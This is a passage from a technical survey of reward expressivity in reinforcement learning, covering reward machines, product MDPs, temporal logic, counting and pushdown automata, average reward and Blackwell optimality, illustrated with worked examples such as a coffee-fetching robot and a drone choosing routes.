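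Under strict priority, the agent will give up any amount of the second reward for the smallest gain in the first, so the second matters only when two options tie exactly on the first. If every available action carries a slightly different risk, the agent just minimises risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. They cite earlier work by Wray and colleagues that relaxes the priority by allowing each objective some slack, so the agent can accept a small loss in the first to improve the second.

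### Objectives with different discount factors

So far all the rewards have shared one discount factor. Pitis shows that even a plain sum of rewards can cause problems when their discount factors differ. In the main example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the two discounted returns.

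| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But an agent that decides afresh each day will face the same choice with the same values tomorrow, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. The theorem assumes that the combined preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow match the preferences it will have tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the two objectives' values. Suppose it also comes from a Markov reward with some discount factor γ. Take two possible futures that are equally good for objective 1 but not for objective 2. Only objective 2 contributes to the difference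 in their combined value, and delaying both futures by one day multiplies that difference by objective 2's discount factor, γ₂, so γ must equal γ₂. The same argument with the objectives swapped shows that γ must equal γ₁. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ, no Markov reward with a single discount factor can give the combined value.

The failure depends on which policies must be ranked. A stationary policy in this example works with a fixed probability p each day, and its value is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. A Markov reward of 1 for work and 0 for play therefore ranks all stationary policies correctly. But the best stationary policy is worth 3.00, and the plan worth 3.20 needs memory. With a single discount factor, memory would not raise the best achievable value.

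Pitis's remedy is a translation that adds a weight for each objective to the state. After each step, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor and divides it by a common discount factor. With a common factor of 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play is multiplied by 5/9 each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the first day, against 0.3 for work, but only 0.28 on the second, so the agent plays once and then works forever. The weight on play can take infinitely many values, although here it only records how many days have passed.

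This makes the plan consistent because the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis objects to this when the days stand for generations, arguing that people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. As a compromise, the agent can mix the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. Pitis tests this in a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value play only once every ten days. With 90 per cent of the weight inherited at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 if those preferences governed every later day.

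## What does a reward machine add, and can it be turned back into an MDP?

Pitis's translation stores a memory of the past in the state. A reward machine leaves the environment as it is and stores the memory in the reward. It is a finite automaton with four parts, used together with a discount factor γ:

- a finite set U of machine states
- a start state u₀ in U
- a transition rule δ, which takes the current machine state u and the latest transition (s, a, s′) and returns the next machine state
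- a reward rule ρ, which gives each machine state its own reward function

When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it earns ρ(u, s, a, s′) and the machine moves to δ(u, s, a, s′).

Published definitions differ in what the machine reads and what the reward depends on. Subramani and colleagues let the reward depend on the next machine state as well as the current one. In *Reward Machines*, the automaton reads labels such as "coffee" or "office", which a separate function assigns to transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces the labels with logical conditions on the environment state. In a finite environment where the designer can choose the labels, the versions that read transitions or labels can express the same goals. A machine that reads only states can't reward an action that isn't recorded in the state, such as the shelf robot's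 choice of colour.

### Fetching coffee

Suppose three squares lie in a row, with a coffee machine on the left, a hall in the middle and an office on the right. A robot starts in the hall and can move left or right. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. Its task is to fetch coffee and then take it to the office.

A reward machine for this task has three states: "no coffee", "coffee" and "done". It starts in "no coffee" and switches to "coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee machine. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns a reward of 1 and the machine switches to "done". All other rewards are 0. The table shows a run in which the robot goes to the office before getting coffee.

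| Step | Move | Arrives at | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | office | no coffee | no coffee | 0 |
| 1 | left | hall | no coffee | no coffee | 0 |
| 2 | left | coffee machine | no coffee | coffee | 0 |
| 3 | right | hall | coffee | coffee | 0 |
| 4 | right | office | coffee | done | 1 |

At γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Steps 0 and 4 are the same transition, from the hall to the office, but they have different rewards. A Markov reward function would have to give them the same reward.

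### From one machine state to three

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward R. The machine always stays in that state and uses R, so each trajectory has the same return as it does under R.

Reward machines are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards, as the robot with two shelves shows. The machine has the states "none", "red" and "blue", which record the colour of the last box. The robot earns 1 when a new box differs in colour from the last one, and 0 otherwise. Under ab and ba, which put a different colour on each shelf, the colour changes at every step after the first, so both policies earn γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9, while aa and bb earn 0. These are the same returns as when the last action was part of the state, but now the robot is in the original environment, where no Markov reward can rank both ab and ba above both aa and bb.

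The proof for Markov rewards relied on ab and ba together making each transition as often as aa and bb together. With a reward machine, the return depends on how often the robot makes each transition *in each machine state*. These totals no longer match, because the robot sometimes puts down a blue box while the machine is in the state "red" under ab and ba, but never does under aa and bb.

The machine also ranks a policy that constraints could not exclude below ab and ba. Under this policy, the robot tosses a coin for the colour of every box, so it changes colour half the time and earns 4.5.

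But constraints can express some goals that reward machines cannot. The expected return under a reward machine is a continuous function of the policy's action probabilities, because the first n steps contribute a polynomial in those probabilities and all later steps together contribute at most γⁿ times a constant. ConSat ranks every policy that meets a threshold above every policy that misses it, so a policy's rank can change abruptly with those probabilities. In the earlier example with one choice and a cost limit of 0.5, ConSat ranks a policy that chooses the costly action with probability 0.5 above one that never chooses it. A policy that chooses it with probability even slightly above 0.5 ranks below both. No continuous score can produce this ranking, so ConSat and reward machines are incomparable.

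Standard reward machines also cannot reproduce noisy rewards, because they output fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) removes this restriction. The restriction doesn't affect how policies rank, since replacing a noisy reward with its mean leaves every expected return the same. It matters more when inferring the machine from observed rewards, because noise could be mistaken for an effect of the past.

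### Building the product MDP

A reward machine and an environment together define an ordinary MDP, the product MDP. For the coffee robot, the construction is as follows:

1. Pair each square with each machine state, which gives nine pairs. The start is (hall, no coffee).
2. For each pair and each action, move the robot as in the original environment, then update the machine.
3. Take the reward from the machine state in the current pair.
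4. Drop the pairs that the robot can never reach, and merge all the "done" pairs into one end state, because no reward follows them.

The table shows the next state for each action, and the highest expected return from each state at γ = 0.9.

| State | Left | Right | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall, no coffee | coffee machine, coffee | office, no coffee | 0.81 |
| office, no coffee | hall, no coffee | office, no coffee | 0.73 |
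| coffee machine, coffee | coffee machine, coffee | hall, coffee | 0.9 |
| hall, coffee | coffee machine, coffee | end, with a reward of 1 | 1 |

The move from the hall to the office now starts from two different states, and only the one with coffee earns a reward. The reward is therefore Markov in the product MDP. In general, if T gives the transition probabilities of the environment, those of the product are

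T′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, s, a, s′), and 0 if not,

and the reward is R′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = ρ(u, s, a, s′).

A stationary policy for the product chooses an action based on the square and the machine state. The robot's history determines the machine state, so this is also a history-dependent policy for the original environment. It needs only enough memory to store one element of U. The policy produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities and step-by-step rewards in both processes, so its expected return is the same.

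The product is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) concludes that, with discounting, some finite-memory policy is optimal for the reward machine in the original environment. In the coffee example, the robot needs to remember only whether it has the coffee.

The product can have up to |S| × |U| states, so an environment with 1,000 states and a machine with 20 can produce as many as 20,000. A learning program doesn't have to build the product in advance, because it can act in the original environment and update the machine's state after each step.

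The program can also use the reward machine to learn faster. Suppose the robot reaches the office without coffee. The program can calculate what the reward and next machine state would have been if the robot had been carrying coffee, so it can learn from that case too. *Reward Machines* describes an algorithm that does this for every machine state after every real step. With Q-learning, the algorithm still converges to an optimal policy, provided the program keeps trying every action in every state.

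### Strictly more expressive, yet equivalent to an MDP

Reward machines are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards defined on the original environment's states. Every problem with a reward machine is still equivalent to an MDP, but each state of that MDP pairs an environment state with a state of the machine.

In the original three squares, a stationary policy can't take account of whether the robot has coffee. If the robot always goes left from the hall, it never reaches the office. If it always goes right, it never gets coffee. Every deterministic stationary policy therefore earns 0. To find the best random one, let p be the probability of going left from the hall, and suppose the robot returns straight to the hall from either end. Let V₀ be the expected return from the hall without coffee and V₁ the expected return with it. A trip to either end and back takes two steps, so

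V₀ = pγ²V₁ + (1−p)γ²V₀

V₁ = (1−p) + pγ²V₁

At γ = 0.9, V₀ reaches its maximum of 0.57 at p = 1/2. The reward machine therefore makes a coin toss the only optimal stationary policy, which no Markov reward in this environment can do.

In the product MDP, the robot can go left when it has no coffee and right when it does, so it earns 0.81 without randomizing. A Markov reward on the product reproduces the reward machine exactly. But this policy isn't one of the stationary policies in the original environment that Markov rewards and reward machines were used to rank.

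The same change explains how a linear return can express the owner's wish for two colours. In the original environment, the point halfway between the occupancy measures of ab and ba is the occupancy measure of the robot that tosses a coin for every box. In the product, the halfway point is the occupancy measure of a robot that chooses its first colour at random and then alternates. This robot earns 9, as linearity requires. The robot that tosses a coin for every box is still in the product, but its occupancy measure is no longer the halfway point, so its return can be 4.5.

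In practice, it matters whether the agent can observe the machine state. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, improve on an earlier system, RMLGym, in which a separate monitor checked the task but the agent couldn't see the monitor's state. The same action in the same environment state could therefore earn different rewards, and the agent couldn't tell why. When they gave the agent the monitor's state, it learned history-dependent tasks more effectively.

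### From formulas to machines

In the 1990s, researchers were already rewarding behaviour that extends over time. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. They write this condition as a formula in a logic of the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", because a reward should depend on what has already happened. The robot earns the reward at every step where the formula is true.

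Their algorithm works back one step at a time to find what the state must record. For example, "coffee arrives now, and somebody has asked for it" is true if coffee arrives now and somebody either asks now or had asked by the previous step. The current state shows whether coffee arrives and whether somebody asks now, but not whether somebody asked earlier, so the algorithm adds that information to the state.

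Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, let the designer specify the memory directly. A program can also derive the memory from a formula, using the theory of formal languages. A language is a set of finite sequences of symbols, and a finite automaton recognises a language if it accepts exactly those sequences. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular, and regular expressions can describe exactly the same languages. *Reward Machines* explains that a reward machine can give different rewards for the same transition only if a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish the histories that led to it.

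Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, use reward machines as a common format for many specification languages. One is temporal logic over finite traces, which has the same operators as LTL but evaluates formulas on finite histories. A designer can therefore check at each step whether the history so far satisfies the formula. One of their tasks comes from a simplified version of the game Minecraft: collect wood and iron in either order, and then use the factory to make a bridge. The formula is

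eventually (wood and eventually factory) and eventually (iron and eventually factory).

To turn it into an automaton, we need one state for each set of requirements that may remain. If only one event happens at a time, the automaton is as follows.

| State | Still required | After wood | After iron | After factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | both materials, then factory | has wood | has iron | start |
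| has wood | iron, then factory | has wood | has both | has wood |
| has iron | wood, then factory | has both | has iron | has iron |
| has both | factory | has both | has both | done |
| done | nothing | done | done | done |

If the agent visits the factory with only wood, it satisfies the first half of the formula. The automaton doesn't need to record this, because the second half still requires iron and another visit to the factory, and that visit will satisfy both halves.

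The last step is to add the rewards. Camacho and colleagues give the reward at every step where the history satisfies the formula, so an agent that has built its bridge would keep earning rewards. In their coffee example, they prevent this by adding a clause that lets the robot reach the office with coffee only at the last step of the history. The formula is then true when the robot delivers the coffee and false afterwards. *Rewarding Behaviors* lists several ways to reward a simple goal: whenever it holds, only the first time, at every step after the first success, or at most once in every k steps. The first option gives the agent a reason to stay at the goal.

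A designer can attach rewards to several formulas. The program runs all their automata in parallel and at each step adds up the rewards of the formulas that are currently true. Camacho and colleagues prove that the resulting machine gives every history the same reward as the original formulas.

However, the machine can be large. The number of automaton states for a single formula can be doubly exponential in its length, although existing tools usually produce far fewer. Combining automata with m₁, …, mₙ states can produce a machine with m₁ × … × mₙ states. Ten two-state automata can therefore produce a machine with 1,024 states, and pairing it with a grid of 11 squares gives up to 11,264 product states.

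*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) avoids listing all the combinations by using a Petri net, in which tokens move between places and parallel subtasks can each have their own token. This shortens the description, but the agent may still have to distinguish just as many arrangements of tokens. The translation from trees to nets is not always exact. If the task is to always stay in an area and the agent leaves it, the net resets that subtask and lets the agent try again, so the net can register success on a trajectory that broke the rule. Schmeil and colleagues prove that the translation is correct for tasks whose formulas no finite history can violate.

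Temporal logic over finite traces cannot describe every regular language. For example, a reward machine with two states can reward every second visit to a square, but this logic has no formula for "an even number of visits". Regular expressions and linear dynamic logic, a more powerful relative of temporal logic, can describe all regular languages. None of these can express a condition on an infinite sequence, such as returning to a charger infinitely often. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives this as the reason temporal logic over infinite sequences can describe objectives that reward machines can't.

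### What finite memory cannot do

A reward machine can count up to a fixed number, but not without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a task that requires unlimited counting, set in a grid world with letters on some squares. The agent has to visit A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it visited A. The number of visits to A varies between episodes and has no upper limit.

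To see why no reward machine can express this goal, suppose the agent chooses a letter at each step. Its only reward is 1, earned when the number of C's after the first B reaches the number of A's before that B. Suppose also that a reward machine with n states ranks all history-dependent policies as this reward does. Because the machine has only n states, two of the numbers 1, 2, …, n + 1, say i and j with i < j, must be such that reading i A's and reading j A's leave it in the same state.

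The short plan is to continue with B, then i C's, then A's forever. The long plan is the same but with j C's. After i A's, both plans earn the reward at the same moment, so they tie. After j A's, only the long plan earns it, so the long plan is better. But the reward machine is in the same state after i A's as after j, and the environment has only one state, so each plan earns the same further rewards in both cases. The machine therefore can't make the plans tie in one case and rank the long one higher in the other.

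This argument holds for every discount factor, but it requires history-dependent policies, because a stationary policy can't stop after an exact number of A's. It therefore doesn't show that counting produces new orderings of stationary policies. Subramani and colleagues don't include machines with counters among their 17 formalisms, and most theorems about such machines concern the sequences they can recognise rather than the policy orderings they can produce.

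If the number of A's has an upper limit, a reward machine can use a separate state for each count. Bester and colleagues note that the number of machine states then grows in proportion to the limit.

### Counters, stacks and variables

A counting reward automaton is a reward machine with one or more counters. At each step it can raise or lower each counter by a fixed whole number, but when choosing its next move it can check only whether each counter is zero. For the task with three letters, it adds 1 for each A and subtracts 1 for each C after the B. It needs only two working states and an end state, however many A's there are.

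Bester and colleagues prove that, for any reward machine, a counting reward automaton with the same number of states and transitions can emulate it by leaving its counters unchanged. With two counters, a counting reward automaton can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, so its rewards can depend on any property of the history that a Turing machine can check.

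*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead. A stack is a list of symbols that the machine can read, add or remove only at the top. The table lists these kinds of memory from weakest to strongest. Each can recognise everything that the ones above it can, and more.

| Memory besides the machine state | A task it makes possible |
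|---|---|
| None | Reward every second visit |
| One counter | Visit C as often as A |
| One stack | Return along the same path in reverse |
| Two or more counters | Any task that a Turing machine can check |

These machines also have product MDPs, but the state must include the contents of the memory. If episodes have no length limit, the product can have infinitely many states. The rewards are still bounded, so with a discount factor below 1 the optimal values exist and the Bellman equations define them, but a program can't store them all in a table.

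A limit on episode length makes the product finite. In 100 steps, a counter that changes by at most 1 can take up to 101 values, and two such counters can have about 10,000 combinations. A counter makes the machine much simpler to write but doesn't make the learning problem smaller. In one task from Bester and colleagues, an agent collects an unknown amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item and delivers everything. Their automaton needs three working states whatever the amount of mail, whereas an ordinary reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counts.

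Donnelly and colleagues use variables as memory. For a rule such as "after moving north by some distance, move south by the same distance", the monitor stores the distance of the first move. This too can produce infinitely many machine states.

The number of possible stack contents can grow faster than the number of counter values. In a maze task from Varricchione and colleagues, an agent has to find a treasure and return by exactly the same path. With four directions, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves. On the way back, the agent needs only the last move it hasn't yet reversed, which is the top symbol on the stack. A policy that uses only this symbol from the stack can be optimal, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the path.

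Whether the top k symbols are enough depends on the task. Varricchione and colleagues give a sufficient condition: states that differ only below the top k symbols must have the same optimal value and the same optimal actions. To check this in practice, they limit the stack's height so that the product is finite.

They tested the difference in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. An agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in all three, but one that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. They also tried a counting reward automaton, which stored the path as a single number in base 4. That number grew exponentially with the length of the path. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent succeeded only in the smallest maze. When they added the method that learns from every possible memory state after each step, the agent failed in all three, because there were exponentially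 many states to update.

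## Can temporal logic and average reward be translated into discounted reward?

Counters and stacks give a reward more memory, but with a discount factor below 1, the distant future still counts for almost nothing. Linear temporal logic (LTL) and limit-average reward do not discount later events. A robot that enters the server room after a million steps breaks the rule "never enter the server room" just as much as one that enters immediately. Discounted rewards, even with a reward machine, cannot reproduce all the policy orderings of either formalism. Whether they can at least reproduce the best policies depends on what the designer knows about the transition probabilities.

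### Formulas and long-run averages

An LTL formula starts from basic statements about a single step, such as "the robot is at the petrol station" or "the robot puts down a red box". The designer joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with four operators that refer to time:

- *next* P: P holds at the following step
- *always* P: P holds now and at every later step
- *eventually* P: P holds now or at some later step
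- P *until* Q: Q holds at some step, and P holds at every step before it

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control tasks with temporal operators. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", and driving a car up a mountain is "eventually goal". The operators can also be nested, so swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is "eventually always up".

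A policy's score is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. For the robot with two shelves, the formula "always, red is followed by blue and blue by red" gives ab and ba a score of 1 and aa and bb a score of 0, so LTL can express "exclusive or". The robot that tosses a coin for every box also scores 0, because it is certain to repeat a colour eventually. The reward machine for the same task scored the coin-tossing robot halfway between the good and bad policies.

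Many results also cover ω-regular goals, the larger class of goals that a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can recognise. For example, "the light is on at every second step, whatever happens in between" is ω-regular, but no LTL formula can express it.

Limit-average reward uses an ordinary reward function R without a discount factor:

J(π) = lim (1/N) E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R(s_{N−1}, a_{N−1}, s_N)] as N → ∞

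In a finite environment, this limit exists for every stationary policy. Under a history-dependent policy, the average may oscillate forever, so Alur and colleagues use the lower limit, the lowest value that the averages approach again and again. The long-run average is the dot product of a reward vector and a vector of long-run frequencies. These frequencies satisfy the same identity as the shelf robot's occupancy measures, so limit-average reward cannot express "exclusive or" either.

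### Staying in a room forever

Subramani and colleagues use a very small environment to separate discounted reward from the other two formalisms. A robot starts in a room, and at each step it can stay or leave. If it leaves, it can never come back. Let π_α be the policy that leaves with probability α at each step.

The LTL goal is "never leave the room". If α is 0, the robot stays forever and the score is 1. If α is above 0, the probability that the robot is still in the room after t steps is (1−α)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero, so the score is 0. A limit-average reward of 1 for each step that starts in the room gives the same two values, because rewards from a finite stay add nothing to an average over infinitely many steps.

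With the same rewards and a discount factor γ, the expected return is

J(π_α) = Σₜ γᵗ(1−α)ᵗ = 1/(1 − γ(1−α)).

| Probability of leaving at each step | "Never leave" | Limit average | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 99 |

A higher discount factor makes the fall steeper, but the fall is still continuous. At γ = 0.9999, a robot that leaves with probability one in a million still gets 99 per cent of the maximum.

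Other rewards don't help, because the expected return under any reward machine is continuous in the policy, a fact we also used to compare reward machines with ConSat. The first n steps can go in only finitely many ways, and the probability of each is a product of action and transition probabilities, so these steps contribute a polynomial in the action probabilities. Since rewards are bounded, the later steps contribute at most γⁿ times a constant. Given any tolerance, we can choose n large enough that the later steps contribute less than a third of it under every policy. A small enough change in the policy then changes the polynomial by less than a third of the tolerance, so the expected return changes by less than the tolerance.

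Subramani and colleagues prove this only for the policies π_α, but they give an explicit bound. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a one-in-a-million chance of leaving changes the return by at most 0.02.

Now suppose a reward machine ranks the policies as "never leave" does. All the policies with α above 0 tie, so they have the same return v. The return is continuous in α, so it must also be v at α = 0. The robot that never leaves then ties with all the others, which contradicts the ordering. The proof assumes only that rewards are bounded, so it also rules out bounded-reward machines with counters or stacks.

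A designer may still prefer the discounted reward. Under the formula "never leave", a robot that stays for a million steps on average ranks no higher than one that leaves immediately, though most owners would prefer the first. The discounted reward gets the best policy right and favors longer stays among the rest, which also makes it more useful to a learning algorithm. It fails to express the formula because it distinguishes between policies that the formula ranks equally.

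The two jumps also differ in whether they remain when the robot can come back. If it returned with probability 0.1 at each step outside, it would spend a share 0.1/(0.1 + α) of its time in the room. This share falls smoothly from 1 as α rises, so the long-run average would no longer jump. The probability that "never leave" holds would still drop from 1 to 0, since a single exit makes it false.

### What discounted reward can express and the others cannot

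Limit-average reward does not depend on the rewards from any finite number of initial steps. Suppose two policies behave identically from step n onwards, and rewards lie between −c and c. After N steps their totals differ by at most 2cn, so their averages differ by at most 2cn/N, which goes to zero. For the agent that chooses between two doors into the same room, n = 1. A reward of a million for the first door adds only 0.001 to the average after a billion steps. A discounted Markov reward of 1 for the first door ranks that door higher, as does the formula "eventually go through the first door".

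An LTL formula cannot give three deterministic policies three different scores in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state. Each policy produces a single trajectory, and the formula is either true or false of it. Suppose a bottling machine has one state and three speeds, and its owner prefers fast to medium and medium to slow. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three speeds produce this ranking with or without discounting, but no LTL formula does.

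The three examples show that Markov reward, LTL and limit-average reward are pairwise incomparable.

| Ordering | Markov reward | LTL | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying forever is best, and all policies that leave tie | No | Yes | Yes |
| The first door is better than the second | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fast is better than medium, and medium is better than slow | Yes | No | Yes |

For any two columns, each has a "yes" in some row where the other has a "no", so they are incomparable. Replacing Markov reward with reward machines would not change any entry in the table, so reward machines are also incomparable with the other two.

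Combining formalisms fills some of these gaps. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) gives a logical goal strict priority and then maximises an average reward. An owner could require the bottling machine to return to its cleaning cycle infinitely often, then choose the policy with the highest output among those that do. The method covers "absolute liveness" goals, meaning that a run that meets the goal would still meet it if any finite sequence of events were added at the start.

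Memory also lets limit-average reward express more goals. A reward machine can record which door the agent used and give a reward of 1 at every later step if it was the first, so the choice affects the long-run average. Alur and colleagues use this idea for two basic kinds of goal. For a reachability goal, "eventually reach the target", the machine gives 0 until the agent arrives and 1 at every step afterwards. The average is 1 on trajectories that reach the target and 0 on the others, so its expected value is the probability of success. For a safety goal, "never enter a bad state", the machine gives 1 until the agent enters one and 0 afterwards. Both machines rank all policies by their probability of satisfying the goal, and the designer can build them without knowing any transition probabilities.

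### Keeping only the best policies

A designer who only wants the best policy does not need a translation that preserves the full ordering of policies. Alur and colleagues call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the new goal is also optimal for the old one. The translation may use the states, actions and state labels, but it must work for all transition probabilities.

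Without that last condition, a designer could always translate an LTL formula into a discounted reward machine. An LTL formula always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs to remember only the state of an automaton. A designer who knew the probabilities could compute this policy and use the copying reward for it. But the designer would then have already solved the problem and wouldn't need the reward.

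When the probabilities are unknown, no discounted reward machine works, even for reachability. Alur and colleagues prove this with a choice between two routes, illustrated here by a drone that has to reach a depot. The fast route gets it there in one step with probability p, and otherwise it crashes. The slow route first takes it to a platform, where at each step it is held back with probability q and otherwise flies on to the depot. By this route, the drone never arrives if q is 1, but it is certain to arrive eventually if q is even slightly below 1.

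Suppose the drone earns 1 at every step from its arrival on, and we multiply the return by 1−γ so that an immediate arrival is worth 1. The two routes are then worth

p for the fast one and γ(1−q)/(1−γq) for the slow one.

At γ = 0.99 and q = 0.999, the slow route is worth 0.09, so the drone will take the fast route even if it crashes half the time.

To extend this to all rewards, suppose some reward machine and discount factor give the right answer for every p and q. When both are 1, the fast route always succeeds and the slow one never does, so the fast route must have a higher return by some margin d. For a large enough n, rewards after step n make almost no difference compared with d. We can then lower q so slightly that the drone will almost certainly still be on the platform after n steps, and lower p slightly too. These changes barely affect the two returns, so the fast route still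 has the higher one. But the slow route now reaches the depot with certainty and the fast one doesn't, so the slow route should have the higher return, which is a contradiction.

As before, extra memory does not change the result, because the proof applies to any bounded reward that depends on the history. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety goals.

### From LTL to average reward

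Limit-average reward does better, but only if the reward function has memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues consider a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. It can wait at home or make a trip to the station and back. Under any memoryless reward function, a car that goes once and then waits forever has the same long-run average as a car that always waits. If the first car is optimal, so is the second, even though it never visits the station. Memoryless rewards fail here even when the designer knows every transition probability.

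A reward machine that reads only labels isn't enough for every formula either. Suppose a robot's goal is to visit the charger infinitely often, and it earns 1 for each step there. A policy that visits every 1,000 steps forever satisfies the formula but has an average reward of only 0.001. A policy with a 90 per cent chance of staying at the charger for good and a 10 per cent chance of breaking down has a higher average, 0.9, even though it can fail. Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine of this kind fails in some environment, because visits can always be rarer than the machine can allow for. They left open whether a machine designed for the particular states and actions could succeed.

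Le and colleagues prove that it can, for every LTL and ω-regular goal. In their simpler construction, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The construction pairs each environment state with the state of an automaton for the formula. It relies on end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and reach any state from any other. With probability 1, a trajectory ends up in an end component, and the states it visits infinitely often determine whether it satisfies the formula.

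Giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it is in an end component where it can satisfy the formula does not ensure that it will. Suppose the component consists of a hall and a charger, and the formula requires the robot to visit the charger. If the robot may also wait in the hall, it could collect the full reward by waiting there forever, without ever visiting the charger.

The construction therefore selects components with exactly one permitted action in each state. An agent that takes only these actions visits every state in the component again and again, so it satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step in a selected component. If the agent ever takes another action there, the machine gives a reward of 0 from then on.

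The proof has two parts. First, a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, because only trajectories that settle into a selected component have an average of 1. Second, for any policy π there is a policy π′ whose average reward is at least as high as the probability that π satisfies the formula. π′ copies π until it reaches a selected component, and then keeps to the permitted actions. Let π* be a policy with the highest average reward. Then

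probability for π ≤ average for π′ ≤ average for π* ≤ probability for π*,

so no policy satisfies the formula with a higher probability than π*. The same chain shows that a policy within 0.01 of the best average is also within 0.01 of the best probability.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record the ones that have occurred. It updates its list of components accordingly, and if a new transition occurs after a deviation, it lets the agent earn rewards again. This requires no knowledge beyond the states, actions and labels, but it makes the machine much larger. With two environment states, two actions and three automaton states, there are 24 conceivable transitions, so the machine has to distinguish almost 17 million sets of transitions, while the simpler construction needs only four machine states.

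### Blackwell optimality and the missing discount factor

Average reward can in turn be reduced to discounted reward if the discount factor is high enough. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor above some threshold. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. Every finite MDP has a stationary, deterministic policy that is Blackwell optimal.

The expected return of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross at only finitely many points. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their order stops changing once γ is above the last crossing. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the result as dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The soda-can robot has two segments.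 The idler is best below γ = 0.4 and the recharger is best above it, so the recharger is Blackwell optimal.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest long-run average reward. As γ approaches 1, (1−γ)J approaches the long-run average, so a policy that is best at every γ near 1 cannot have a lower average than another. However, an algorithm run at a single γ might return a policy that is optimal at that γ but not Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, therefore define the Blackwell discount factor, above which *every* discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, and prove that it exists in every finite MDP. An ordinary algorithm for discounted rewards, run with γ above this factor, also solves the average-reward problem.

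Blackwell's result is compatible with the impossibility proof because the threshold depends on the transition probabilities. If the drone crashes half the time on the fast route and q is 0.999, γ must be above about 0.999 for the drone to take the slow route. If q is 0.999999, γ must be above about 0.999999, so no γ chosen in advance is high enough for every q.

Partial knowledge of p and q can be enough to choose a suitable discount factor. If the designer knows only that both are multiples of 1/1,000, then γ = 0.999999 gives the correct choice for every possible p and q. The hardest case is p = q = 0.999, where the slow route is worth 0.999001 at this discount factor, slightly more than the fast one.

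General bounds on the threshold use the same kind of information. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) assumes bounded integer rewards and transition probabilities with a known common denominator, and notes that no bound is possible without such assumptions. Probabilities estimated as frequencies in a dataset can have a known common denominator, but the bound then applies to the estimated environment and not necessarily to the real one. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) bounds the logarithm of 1/(1−γ) at the threshold, and improves on earlier bounds by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

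Published translations from LTL to discounted reward have the same weakness. Alur and colleagues describe one that uses the product of the environment and an automaton, with one discount factor in accepting states and a higher one elsewhere. They show that the two factors can be replaced by one by using the higher factor everywhere and adding a small chance of termination in accepting states. For each environment and formula, the translation preserves optimal policies once the discount factor is high enough. The required value depends on the transition probabilities, so in practice designers pick a large value and hope it suffices.

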